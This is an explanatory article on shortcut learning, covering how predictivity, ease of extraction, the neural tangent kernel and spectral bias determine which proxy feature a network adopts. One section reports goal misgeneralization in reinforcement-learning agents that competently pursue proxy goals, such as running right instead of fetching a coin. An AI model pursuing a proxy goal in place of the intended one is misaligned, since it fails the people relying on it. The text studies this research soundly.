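# Feature learnability and salience as predictors of which proxy a network adopts

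## When training data fits more than one explanation

The examples used to train a neural network often fit more than one rule. Suppose a designer wants a classifier that separates computer code from prose, but in the training texts all the code has Spanish comments and names, and all the prose is in English. A network could label every text correctly by sorting on either language or the presence of code. Testing it on new texts from the same collection would not show which rule it had learned, because those texts would have the same pattern. Research on feature learnability and salience is about which rule a network learns, why, and whether anyone can predict this before training starts.

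| | Contains code | Ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | in the training set, label "code" | missing |
| **English** | missing | in the training set, label "prose" |

The language rule and the code rule agree in the two filled cells of this grid and disagree in the two missing ones. For example, the language rule groups a Spanish essay with the code, while the code rule groups it with the prose. Only texts from the missing cells can show which rule the network has learned. When researchers ran this experiment on a language model, the trained classifier sorted texts by language.

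### The basic terms

A *feature* is any property computable from the input, such as the language of a text, its length or the presence of code. The *intended feature* is the one the designer wants the network to use, which here is code. A *proxy* is a feature that correlates with the label in training and that the network uses in place of the intended one. In the grid, language is a candidate proxy, and it becomes a proxy if the network sorts by it. Much of the literature uses "shortcut" or "spurious feature" instead. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat "shortcut" and "spurious" as near-synonyms, with "spurious" used more for accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" more for features that networks readily adopt.

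*Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label in the training data. In the grid, language and code both have a predictivity of 100%. If the designer partly fills the missing cells, so that 50 of 1,000 training texts are Spanish prose or English code, with labels that follow the code, then code still predicts every label but language predicts only 95% of them. The *counter-evidence rate* is the share of training examples in which the proxy and the intended feature point to different answers, here 5%. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower version that counts only the examples where the spurious feature occurs without the intended one. In the grid, only the Spanish prose would count.

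Networks sometimes prefer the less predictive of two features, though predictivity alone would give them no reason to choose language at 95% over code at 100%. Hermann and colleagues introduced the term *availability* for whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its predictivity alone would justify. The term doesn't identify the cause, but their working idea is that a feature is available when the network can easily extract it from the input.

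Finally, *reliance* is how far a trained network's outputs depend on a given feature, measured on inputs where the features disagree. If the designer tries 200 texts from the missing cells and the network sorts 180 of them by language, it relies heavily on language. Reliance is easy to confuse with predictivity, which is a property of the data rather than of the trained network. For example, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in a large collection of sentence pairs, the odds that a pair is labeled "contradiction" are 2.86 times higher when the word *never* is present. That alone does not show whether a network trained on the collection relies on *never* at all.

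### What training does

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training uses a *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels. Classifiers usually use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. *Gradient descent* computes how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope in every parameter and η is the size of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

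The loss depends only on the outputs for the training examples, so two rules that give the same outputs on those examples have the same loss. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, built a small arithmetic task where this happens. In each training example, the network receives two numbers, y − 2 and y + 2, and must output y. Adding two to the first number and subtracting two from the second both work on every example. On a new input such as 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary training on 200 examples, the language model Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule in 65.3% of test cases and the second in 34.7%.

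Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of the parameters can both score well on the training data and still differ on the test data. Because the loss doesn't distinguish between them, which one training arrives at depends on the network's inductive biases, meaning its tendency towards some functions over others, and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

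Two more concepts help explain where those biases come from. A network computes a series of intermediate lists of numbers between input and output, layer by layer, and the list at a given layer is its *internal representation* of the input. A *linear readout* multiplies each number in the list by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If some choice of weights makes the sum high for Spanish texts and low for English ones, a linear readout can recover language from that representation. The last step of an ordinary classifier is itself a linear readout, so a feature that one weighted sum can isolate is readily available to it, while a feature that needs several further layers of computation is not. Researchers also train separate small classifiers, known as probes, to find out what a representation contains. A probe can show that a feature is present but not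 that the network uses it, a distinction central to the best-known case in the field.

### The lexical-overlap case

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", so the correct label is "entailment". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, noticed that a network could label this pair correctly without tracking who paid whom, by predicting entailment whenever all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise. They named this rule the lexical overlap heuristic.

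MNLI, the standard training set for the task, has 392,702 sentence pairs. The hypothesis uses only words from the premise in 2,158 pairs labelled "entailment" and in 261 pairs with another label. The rule that full overlap means entailment is therefore right for about 89% of the pairs it applies to, which later papers round to 90%. The 261 exceptions make up only about one in 1,500 examples in the whole training set, and even they are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (for example, the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care"). A network could get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it sees this pattern.

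To see what networks had learned, McCoy and colleagues generated the HANS test set, 30,000 new pairs in which the hypothesis always repeats material from the premise but the correct label is "entailment" only half the time. The set covers lexical overlap and two stricter versions of it, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause or phrase from it. HANS fills the missing cells in the grid. Their strongest network was BERT, which was first trained on a massive amount of general text and then trained further, or *fine-tuned*, on MNLI. BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On HANS, it was nearly always right when overlap and entailment went together. On pairs that broke the rule, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, and it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer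 called the judge").

The network could use word order, but its original training data gave it little reason to. Lovering and colleagues point to earlier work that recovered who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. And when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, an increase of about 8%, the same architecture did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. But the added pairs apparently replaced one proxy with a smaller one. When the team withheld some sentence types from these pairs, BERT handled some of those types and failed on others. It mislabeled every passive premise whose correct label was "entailment", probably because most of the passives it saw in the added pairs had the other label.

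The pattern persists in newer models. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a small subset of MNLI. Both scored at least 92% on ordinary MNLI pairs and above 99% on the HANS pairs where the rule works. On the pairs that break the rule, they scored 39.2% and 45.1%, much better than BERT's worst cases but still below the 50% expected by chance. The comparison with BERT is loose because the training set was small, and the results are not direct evidence about the largest models of 2026.

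### From classifiers to agents

A classifier gives one answer per input, whereas reinforcement learning trains an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a video game. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and it sometimes receives a *reward*, a number the designer assigned to certain outcomes. Its *policy* is the function from its observations so far to its next action, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. The framework of Shah and colleagues covers both settings, with labels as the outputs of a classifier and actions as those of an agent.

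Rewards, like labels, can fit more than one explanation. An agent that has always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level can earn full reward by seeking the coin or by running right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found that such an agent generally ran right when they moved the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent still acts capably in a changed environment but earns little reward, appearing to optimize a different reward from the one used in training. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They use "goal" to describe behaviour, so the definition doesn't require the network to contain a desire or a stored representation of a goal.

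Another of their examples shows how goal misgeneralization differs from a failure of capability. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. The reward had been correct throughout training, which separates goal misgeneralization from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification, where the developer or user supplies a goal that poorly represents the one they meant.

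Identifying the goal an agent pursues differs from identifying the feature a classifier uses. A classifier's output on a single Spanish essay is evidence about its rule, but an agent's goal can be inferred only from a whole course of actions, and only if the agent is competent enough for its errors to have a direction. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore evaluates agents twice. It first checks that they do well on levels where the intended goal and the proxy goal call for the same behaviour. Then, on "distinguishing" levels, where the two goals call for different behaviour, it also scores them by the proxy goal, which was never used as a reward in training. A low true reward with a high proxy score suggests that the agent has the wrong goal, while low scores on both suggest incompetence.

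An agent's training data also depends on what the agent does. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, an agent earned reward by chopping trees that grew back more slowly as they became scarce. While the agent was unskilled, trees were plentiful and chopping faster always earned more reward. Situations that distinguish "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible" arose only after it had become good at chopping, and by then it was stripping most of its environments bare. An agent's designer therefore may not be able to count the counterexamples before training starts, as the designer of a classifier can with a dataset.

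### What an advance prediction requires

Theory so far better explains when a network could learn a wrong goal than which wrong goal it will learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralization. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy that tracks the reward in training but diverges from it later. They note that almost every realistic task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases. They expect the proxies that networks adopt to be easier to learn than the intended goal. This is a reasonable guess, but researchers can't use it to predict which proxy a network will adopt until they can measure ease of learning without first looking at the result.

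A claim counts as an advance prediction only if it rests on a measurement made before the training run it forecasts. The measurement may come from the training data, the network's starting state, or earlier runs on other features. Inspecting the finished network is diagnosis. Ravuru and Srivastava rewrite a text to remove a suspect cue while keeping the meaning, then measure how much the trained classifier's answer shifts. Of ten cues their method had found in MNLI, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa, a similar network, on six. The tests came after training, so they predicted neither result. They do count against any forecast that uses the data alone, because the two networks learned from the same sentence pairs but depended on different numbers of cues.

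In 2019, McCoy and colleagues partly predicted which heuristics networks would adopt. Based on the counts of supporting and contradicting examples in MNLI, they expected networks to adopt the overlap heuristics, and the networks behaved as though they had. Based on the architectures, they also expected a network that ignores word order to adopt the lexical overlap heuristic, and one that works on parse trees to adopt the heuristic about complete clauses and phrases. These predictions were less accurate, as all four networks failed on examples of all three heuristics. They also left open how many contradicting examples it would take to dislodge a heuristic.

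If a network's random starting values can change which feature it adopts, a measurement of learnability or salience can give at most a probability for a single run, and a fair test needs many runs or many pairs of features. When two features both fit every training label, choosing between them by predictivity is no better than guessing, so a useful measurement must predict the adopted feature correctly more than 50% of the time.

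## How networks trade reliability against ease of extraction

Researchers have given networks equally predictive features and checked which one they use, to find out what besides predictivity determines the choice. They have then made the preferred feature less reliable to see at what point the networks stop preferring it.

### Equally reliable features

Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) used generated images of a single object that could have any of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In one training set, shape and colour always varied together, so either was enough to predict the label, and texture was irrelevant. In another, shape and texture varied together and colour was irrelevant. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, then fitted linear probes to the upper layers to see which features the networks still represented.

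Both networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. After AlexNet trained on the first set, a probe could read colour from it almost perfectly, but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training, even though shape predicted every label.

The same ranking was present before training. A network with random parameters still responds differently to different images, so a probe can often read features from it. In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest feature to read, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that probing an untrained network could help predict, with little computation, which features it might use. This would count as an advance prediction, but the evidence for it is weak because the experiment had only two pairs of features, and random guessing would get both right one time in four. The probes also measured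 only which features the networks represented, not which ones they used.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested which cues determine a network's outputs. The images showed simple figures that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. There were three labels, and in training all four cues always matched the correct one. In testing, the cues varied independently, and the researchers scored each network four times, once with each cue as the right answer. A network that uses only colour scores 100% on the colour test and 33.3%, the chance level, on the other three.

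The researchers tried three kinds of network: a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network (ResNet-20), and a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them. All three scored close to 100% on colour. The feedforward network and the Vision Transformer were at chance on the other cues, while ResNet-20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking was stable over ten random starts. When they removed colour from the predictive cues, size became dominant.

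In the same test on photographs of faces, the networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, but less strongly. None of the three cues accounted for all of the networks' accuracy on images where the cues agreed, so the networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled. This is a problem for forecasts about natural data, because they can rank only the features that someone thought to list.

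To explain the ranking, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could reach a training error below 1% when trained on that cue alone. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 parameters could not fully learn orientation. ResNet-20 preferred the cues in exactly this order. A random ordering of four cues would match it one time in 24, so this evidence is somewhat stronger than the evidence for untrained decodability. A designer could also make this measurement before the main training run, because it only requires training on each cue separately, but the researchers made it after they had observed the ranking.

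### A less reliable feature can win

Hermann and Lampinen also gave networks a choice between an easy feature and a harder, more reliable one. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. The first half contained the easy feature, which a single weighted sum can compute. The second half contained the hard feature, the parity of two particular digits. Parity is 1 if exactly one of the two digits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither digit alone gives information about the parity, so no weighted sum of the digits can compute it, and a network needs at least one intermediate layer.

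The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples. The researchers varied how often the easy feature matched the label, from 50% to 100%, and trained a five-layer network on 256 examples at each setting. They then measured the network's reliance on each feature using test inputs where the other feature had no relation to the label.

When the easy feature was unreliable, the network relied on parity, but it switched to the easy feature before the two were equally reliable. When the easy feature had a predictivity of 80%, the network already relied on it more than on parity, which had a predictivity of 90%. This made the network less accurate than it could have been, because at these settings the two features disagree on 26% of examples, and parity is right in about 69% of those cases.

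The network's state before training again predicted which feature it would favor. A probe could decode the easy feature from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy, but could decode parity only at chance. Even when the easy feature had a predictivity of just 65%, the network learned it first, then relied on it less as it learned parity.

This experiment shows that ease of extraction can outweigh reliability, but it compares only two levels of ease. To measure how much extra ease makes up for a given loss of reliability, researchers need to vary ease in small steps while keeping everything else fixed.

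### Separate controls for predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues built a dataset with this kind of control in 2023. They start with a label y, which is +1 or −1, and draw two numbers for each example. One is z_s, the candidate proxy (s stands for "shortcut"), and the other is z_c, the intended feature (c stands for "core"). Both come from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, whose centre depends on the label:

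(z_s, z_c) given y ~ N( (yμ_s, yμ_c), [1, σ; σ, 1] )

Each number has a variance of 1 around its centre, and σ is the correlation between the two numbers within a class. The best guess of y from either number alone is its sign, so a feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches y. A feature is more reliable when its centres are further from zero. For example, μ = 1.04 gives a predictivity of 85%, and μ = 1.28 gives 90%.

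The network receives z_s and z_c mixed together in a list of 100 numbers, x. For each feature, the researchers pick a random direction w of length 1 in this 100-dimensional space and compute αwz. They then add the results for the two features to get x. The factor α is the feature's *amplification*. Raising it is like making a feature louder, or repeating it in more places in the input. It doesn't change the sign of z, so predictivity stays the same. It also removes no information, since the network could cancel a 64-fold amplification by making the corresponding weights 64 times smaller.

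The second control is *nesting*. Before adding a feature to x, the researchers can pass it through random network layers. These layers distort the feature but preserve its order, so the information is still there. Adding more layers makes the calculation needed to recover the feature more complicated.

### Measuring shortcut bias

To see which feature a trained network uses, Hermann and colleagues test it on 900 points, arranged in a 30-by-30 grid that covers all combinations of low and high values of z_s and z_c. They then compute

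reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

where n is the number of test points, ŷ is the network's answer at each point and Σ adds up the results over all the points. The first sum is large when the answers follow the sign of the proxy, and the second is large when they follow the sign of the intended feature. If ŷ takes the values 0 and 1, the score is +1 for a network that uses only the proxy, −1 for one that uses only the intended feature, and 0 for one that follows both equally.

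This score can't show by itself whether a network uses the proxy too much. A less reliable feature can still contain useful information, so the best possible classifier may use it too. The researchers therefore compare the network with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors that the data allow. For Gaussian data like these, a standard statistical method called linear discriminant analysis finds it. The *shortcut bias* is then

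bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance from the network's makes a big difference, because the same reliance can reflect different amounts of bias depending on the proxy's predictivity. In the main experiments, the intended feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the correlation σ is 0.6. If the proxy also has a predictivity of 0.9, the optimal classifier weights both features equally, so a network with a reliance of 0 has no bias. If the proxy's predictivity is 0.85, the formulas imply that the optimal classifier gives the proxy only about 40% as much weight as the intended feature, for a reliance of about −0.67. The same network then has a bias of about +0.67. At a predictivity of about 0.78, the proxy adds nothing to what the intended feature provides, so the optimal classifier ignores it.

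### What the controlled experiments found

For each setting, Hermann and colleagues trained on 3,200 examples and averaged the results of 10 runs. The standard network had eight layers. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favoured the one with more amplification. They also overused a less reliable proxy if it was amplified enough, for example one with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the intended feature. Changing the correlation to 0.4 or 0.8 produced a similar pattern.

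Hermann and colleagues describe a positive bias as the network preferring the proxy, but it only means that the network uses the proxy more than it should. At a predictivity of 0.85, the bias would have to exceed about 0.67 before the network followed the proxy more than the intended feature. The example network they plot has a bias of 0.53. At that predictivity, it would heavily overuse the proxy but still follow the intended feature slightly more.

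Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. The bias also depended on the activation function, the operation a network applies to each number between layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Without an activation function, a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has, and these linear networks showed little bias. Adding one intermediate layer with ReLU was enough to produce the bias. This agrees with a theorem that the same researchers proved for a simplified two-layer network.

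Nesting had a similar effect. When both features had the same amplification, networks favoured the one that passed through fewer random layers. This result comes from 3 runs per setting instead of 10.

The next experiment replaced the two numbers with images of a circle and a square, in which the colour of each shape encoded the value of one feature. The size of the circle replaced amplification. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, became more biased towards the circle as the circle's area grew from one to five times that of the square. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards it even when it was the less reliable of the two.

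This could help explain why image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object. To test the idea on more natural images, Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. The bird matched the label in 99% of the training images, and the researchers varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on test images where bird and background disagreed fell sharply, and much further than an optimal classifier's would. Networks trained to predict whether a celebrity's face had been labelled "attractive" were similarly oversensitive to whether the person was smiling.

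The networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, removed parts of the background or turned the background grey. These Waterbirds results fit the account from the synthetic data, but the changes don't separate predictivity from ease of extraction as well as amplification does. A larger bird is also easier to identify, and a background with missing parts or no colour contains less information about whether it shows land or water. The type of background still predicts the label as well as before, but the network may no longer be able to recover it fully from the image.

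### Do transformers make the same trade?

The 2023 experiments used plain and convolutional networks. Current language models are transformers, which usually read text as a sequence of discrete symbols. Amplification has no obvious equivalent for such input, because a symbol can't be made 64 times larger.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, instead controls ease of extraction through the difficulty of a parity problem. Each feature is a string of d digits, and its value depends on whether the number of ones among a hidden half of those digits is odd or even. Longer strings are harder because the network has to work out which digits matter. Paren sets predictivity by adding random label errors. In tests on a small GPT-style transformer and a plain feedforward network, string length and predictivity mattered for both. With only one feature to learn, low predictivity impaired the transformer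 less than the feedforward network, but long strings impaired it more.

That comparison is limited because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the other network at the same width setting, and the two also differed in learning rate and in the methods used to prevent overfitting. Paren presents the results as a contrast between these particular networks, not as a test of which architecture is better. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) also tested transformers on functions of ones and zeros, with noise in the inputs. It attributes their failures to a bias towards functions whose output rarely changes when a single digit changes. Parity is the opposite, because changing any relevant digit reverses the answer.

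Two of Paren's experiments made features compete. In the first, one feature always had 8 digits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the other had between 6 and 12 digits and a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. The two networks behaved similarly, and with at least 80,000 training examples both learned to use the best feature in every case. Hermann and Lampinen used 256 examples, so a small training set may explain part of what they saw.

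More data did not always help. In the second experiment, five short features had a predictivity of 0.6 and a sixth, longer one was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks mostly failed to use the perfect feature when it had ten or more digits. When Paren supplied fresh examples at every step, the feedforward network improved, but the transformer often did worse and never learned the longest versions of the perfect feature. The number of training steps was fixed, so the transformer might have learned them with more training.

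In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) blended an artificial texture into photographs of ten kinds of object to serve as a proxy. They separately varied its reliability (how often it matched the object's class) and its visibility (how strong it looked). They then trained small classifiers on seven fixed representations of the images: the raw pixels and the outputs of six pretrained networks, three of them vision transformers. The table gives the average share of test images that the classifiers sorted by texture when texture and object disagreed.

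| Strength of the texture | Matches the class 10% of the time (chance) | Matches 75% | Matches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.3% | 18.9% | 60.3% |
| 0.25 | 4.3% | 24.9% | 78.6% |
| 0.35 | 4.9% | 29.3% | 85.5% |
| 0.50 | 5.6% | 34.3% | 90.3% |

The share increases along every row and down every column, so both factors matter here too. Within this range, reliability had the larger effect. A faint texture that was always right attracted more classifications than a strong one that was right 75% of the time. Strength may matter partly because the texture obscures the object. In the first column, where the texture is useless as a clue, accuracy on the same conflicting images still fell from 70.4% to 52.0% as the texture got stronger.

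Because the pretrained networks stayed fixed, the table shows which features a new classifier uses from an existing representation, not which features a transformer would learn from scratch. Park and colleagues tested this by training a small vision transformer on simple images of four shapes and four textures. When texture was highly predictive in training, the transformer classified 93.7% of conflicting images by texture, compared with 87.9% for a small convolutional network.

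It is less clear whether transformers are more prone to shortcuts than other networks. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) describes an experiment in which each training image had a small white patch whose position gave away the label. When the patch was removed at test time, vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least, with plain networks in between. The patch was always fully predictive, so the experiment doesn't show how the networks would trade ease against reliability. The order was reversed in another of Park and colleagues' experiments, which used textured handwritten digits. After training on images whose texture perfectly predicted the label, a small attention-based network still classified 48.0% of conflicting images correctly, compared with 3.2% for a small convolutional network. Both kinds of network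 trade reliability against ease, but the ranking of architectures seems to depend on the task and the proxy.

### What "availability" explains

Hermann and colleagues define availability by its effect on which features a network uses, so explanations that appeal to it can easily become circular. If a network overuses the background of an image, the background is more available by definition, so its availability can't explain the overuse. Some of their own reasoning has this form. In the first Waterbirds experiment, they saw that networks used the background more than an optimal classifier would and concluded that the background was more available than the bird.

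The experiments that set availability in advance avoid this problem. Researchers choose the amplification value before training and define it without reference to what any network does. The prediction that more amplification leads to more reliance could have been wrong, and for linear networks it largely was. Nesting, object size and the length of a parity problem are also set in advance and defined independently of network behavior. Researchers can test each of these four factors separately as a possible cause, and "availability" is a convenient name for the ones that turn out to increase reliance.

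But these controls only compare features within one artificial setup. Comparing features like "contains code" and "is in Spanish" requires a measure that applies to any feature. Paren lists several candidates from earlier work, including how well a linear probe can read the feature before training, how few parameters a network needs to learn it, and how short a description of it can be. Paren expects such measures to agree closely in practice, since they all reflect how much information it takes to describe the feature.

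The agreement may not be perfect even in simple cases. Scimeca and colleagues also trained ResNet-20 to use one cue, shifted its parameters by a random amount, and retrained it on data where all the cues agreed. Networks first trained to use colour kept using it even after large shifts, while the others moved towards colour. By this test, shape was more stable than size, although size took fewer parameters to learn and ResNet-20 preferred it in ordinary training.

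A good measure of availability would also not be enough to predict which feature a network uses. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports availability values for a small two-layer network trained on two datasets of handwritten digits, one with a colour added as a shortcut and the other with a patch. The shortcut was more available than the digit in both datasets, but the network was more accurate on the shortcut only early in training, and it went on to partially learn the digits as well.

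## Why some features are fitted faster

A short calculation for very wide networks shows why training would fit one feature before another, as it did with the shortcuts in the handwritten-digit datasets. It starts from the fact that a training step on one example also changes the network's output on other examples.

### How the error shrinks

Let f(x) be the network's output on an input x, and let the loss L be half the sum of the squared errors. When gradient descent takes very small steps, training behaves like a continuous process called *gradient flow*, in which the parameters θ change at the rate −η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate.

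All the outputs depend on the same parameters, so a change that improves one output moves the others too. The *neural tangent kernel* measures by how much:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output on x responds to each parameter. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. K is large when the outputs on two inputs respond to the same parameters in the same way, as they might for two Spanish texts.

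Let e be the list of errors on the training examples, meaning the labels minus the outputs. Under gradient flow it changes as

de/dt = −ηKe

where K now stands for the table of kernel values for every pair of training examples. Some patterns of error keep their shape as they shrink, because applying K to them only multiplies them by a number. Such a pattern is an *eigenvector* of K, and the number is its *eigenvalue*, λ. Any list of errors is a sum of eigenvectors, so we can follow each one separately. If K stays constant, the error along eigenvector i is

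eᵢ(t) = eᵢ(0) exp(−ηλᵢt)

Suppose K has eigenvalues 10 and 1. At ηt = 0.5, the error along the first eigenvector has fallen to exp(−5), or 0.7% of its starting value. The error along the second is still at exp(−0.5), or 61%.

Two training texts are enough to produce these eigenvalues. Let K be 5.5 between each text and itself and 4.5 between the two texts, so that a training step on one text moves the output on the other almost as much as its own. The eigenvalue is then 10 for equal errors on both texts and 1 for opposite errors. If the labels are 1 and 0 and both outputs start at 0, the outputs at ηt = 0.5 are 0.69 and 0.30. The network has almost exactly learned the average of the two labels but only 39% of the difference between them, because it is slow to separate inputs that its kernel treats as similar.

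A feature also assigns a value to every training example, so it is a pattern of the same kind, and the network fits it quickly if it lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Reducing an error to 1% of its starting size takes about 4.6/(ηλ) units of time, so an eigenvalue a thousand times smaller requires a thousand times as much training. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) calls the preference severe when the eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude and mild when they cluster together. Its version for discrete steps of size h multiplies the error by (1 − hλ) at each step. In the example, ten steps of size 0.05 leave 0.1% and 60% of the errors, close to the continuous result.

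### When the kernel stays fixed

K depends on the current parameters, so it usually changes during training. But in a very wide network, small changes to each parameter are enough to change the output a lot, so the gradients that make up K hardly change. In the limit of infinite width, K keeps its starting value, which is called the *lazy regime*. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) points out that the eigenvalues of this starting kernel then determine the network's inductive biases. In this regime, a designer could predict those biases by computing the kernel before training.

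The approximation is also reasonable over any stretch of training too short for the gradients to change much. It fails when the hidden layers learn to compute something new, called *feature learning*. A distinction that the starting kernel barely captured can then become easy to fit. The exponential formula also requires squared loss. With the logarithmic loss of an ordinary classifier, the errors along different eigenvectors affect each other even if K is fixed.

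### Slowly varying functions come first

In many networks, the features with large eigenvalues are functions whose output varies slowly as the input changes, though the formula doesn't identify them. The tendency to fit slowly varying functions first is called *spectral bias*.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this bias by training a six-layer ReLU network, with 256 units per layer, to fit a sum of ten sine waves. The waves went through 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles as the input went from 0 to 1, and the network trained on 200 evenly spaced points. Every hundred steps, the researchers broke the network's output into its component waves to see how much of each it had learned.

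The network learned the slow waves first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that the fastest wave contributed a hundred times as much to the squared error as the slowest. So the network wasn't simply starting with whatever would reduce the loss most.

The network's weights grew as it fitted faster waves. Rahaman and colleagues suggest this as one reason it fitted slow waves first, because small weights limit how sharply the output can vary and gradient descent enlarges them only gradually. They also found that shifting the trained parameters in random directions damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones. Fast waves depend on precise combinations of many parameters, so fewer parameter settings produce them.

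Xu, Zhang and colleagues independently discovered the same effect and named it the frequency principle. In *Frequency Principle* (2019), they trained a network with one wide hidden layer on sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x, and it learned the three waves in that order. They then tested for the effect on handwritten digits and small photographs by splitting the labels into two parts. For each image, the slowly varying part is the average label of nearby training images, with closer ones given more weight, and the rapidly varying part is the remainder. Three kinds of network, including the large image classifier VGG16, fitted the slowly varying part faster.

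"Frequency" in this research means how quickly a function's output changes across the space of possible inputs, not how often a cue occurs in the training data. For example, the rule "answer contradiction if *never* is present" isn't a high-frequency function just because *never* appears in half of the sentence pairs rather than one in a hundred.

Xu and colleagues distinguish the frequency of the function from image to label from the frequency of an image, which measures how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Suppose a label depends on the strength of a fine checkerboard pattern. The image has a high frequency, but a single weighted sum of the pixels can measure the pattern's strength, so the function varies slowly. Spectral bias therefore doesn't imply that networks will ignore fine textures.

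Parity is an extreme case of a high-frequency function, which fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a network learned a weighted sum before a parity. Xu and colleagues also trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten binary digits, labelled by the parity of the whole string. A sample this small contains low-frequency patterns that arise by chance. The network fitted these patterns and failed on the other strings.

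The order in which a network fits features matters most when training stops early. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two digits after adding a wave to the labels as noise. When the wave varied slowly, the network fitted it from the start, which made it less accurate on new images. When the wave varied rapidly, the network learned the real distinction first, so its error on new images fell, then rose as it began to fit the noise.

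### How the shape of the data changes the order

Whether a function varies slowly also depends on where the data lie. Rahaman and colleagues placed the points from their wave experiment on a closed curve shaped like a flower, and gave the network the two coordinates of each point. The target was still a sum of waves along the curve, now with 20 to 200 cycles. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the fast waves.

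At position z, a flower with L petals is at a distance from the centre of

R(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz)

On a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals, a wave that goes through 20 cycles along the curve is exactly 2R − 2, where R is the distance to the centre. The network can compute the wave from this distance, which varies slowly across the plane. On a plain circle, the distance is the same everywhere, so the network has to produce all 20 cycles as the input moves around the circle.

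Whether a feature is low-frequency therefore depends on how the inputs represent it. For example, the language of a text might be a complicated function of its letters but a simple function of a pretrained network's internal representation. A classifier trained on the same labels would then learn features in a different order depending on which of the two it receives as input.

### Proofs and exceptions

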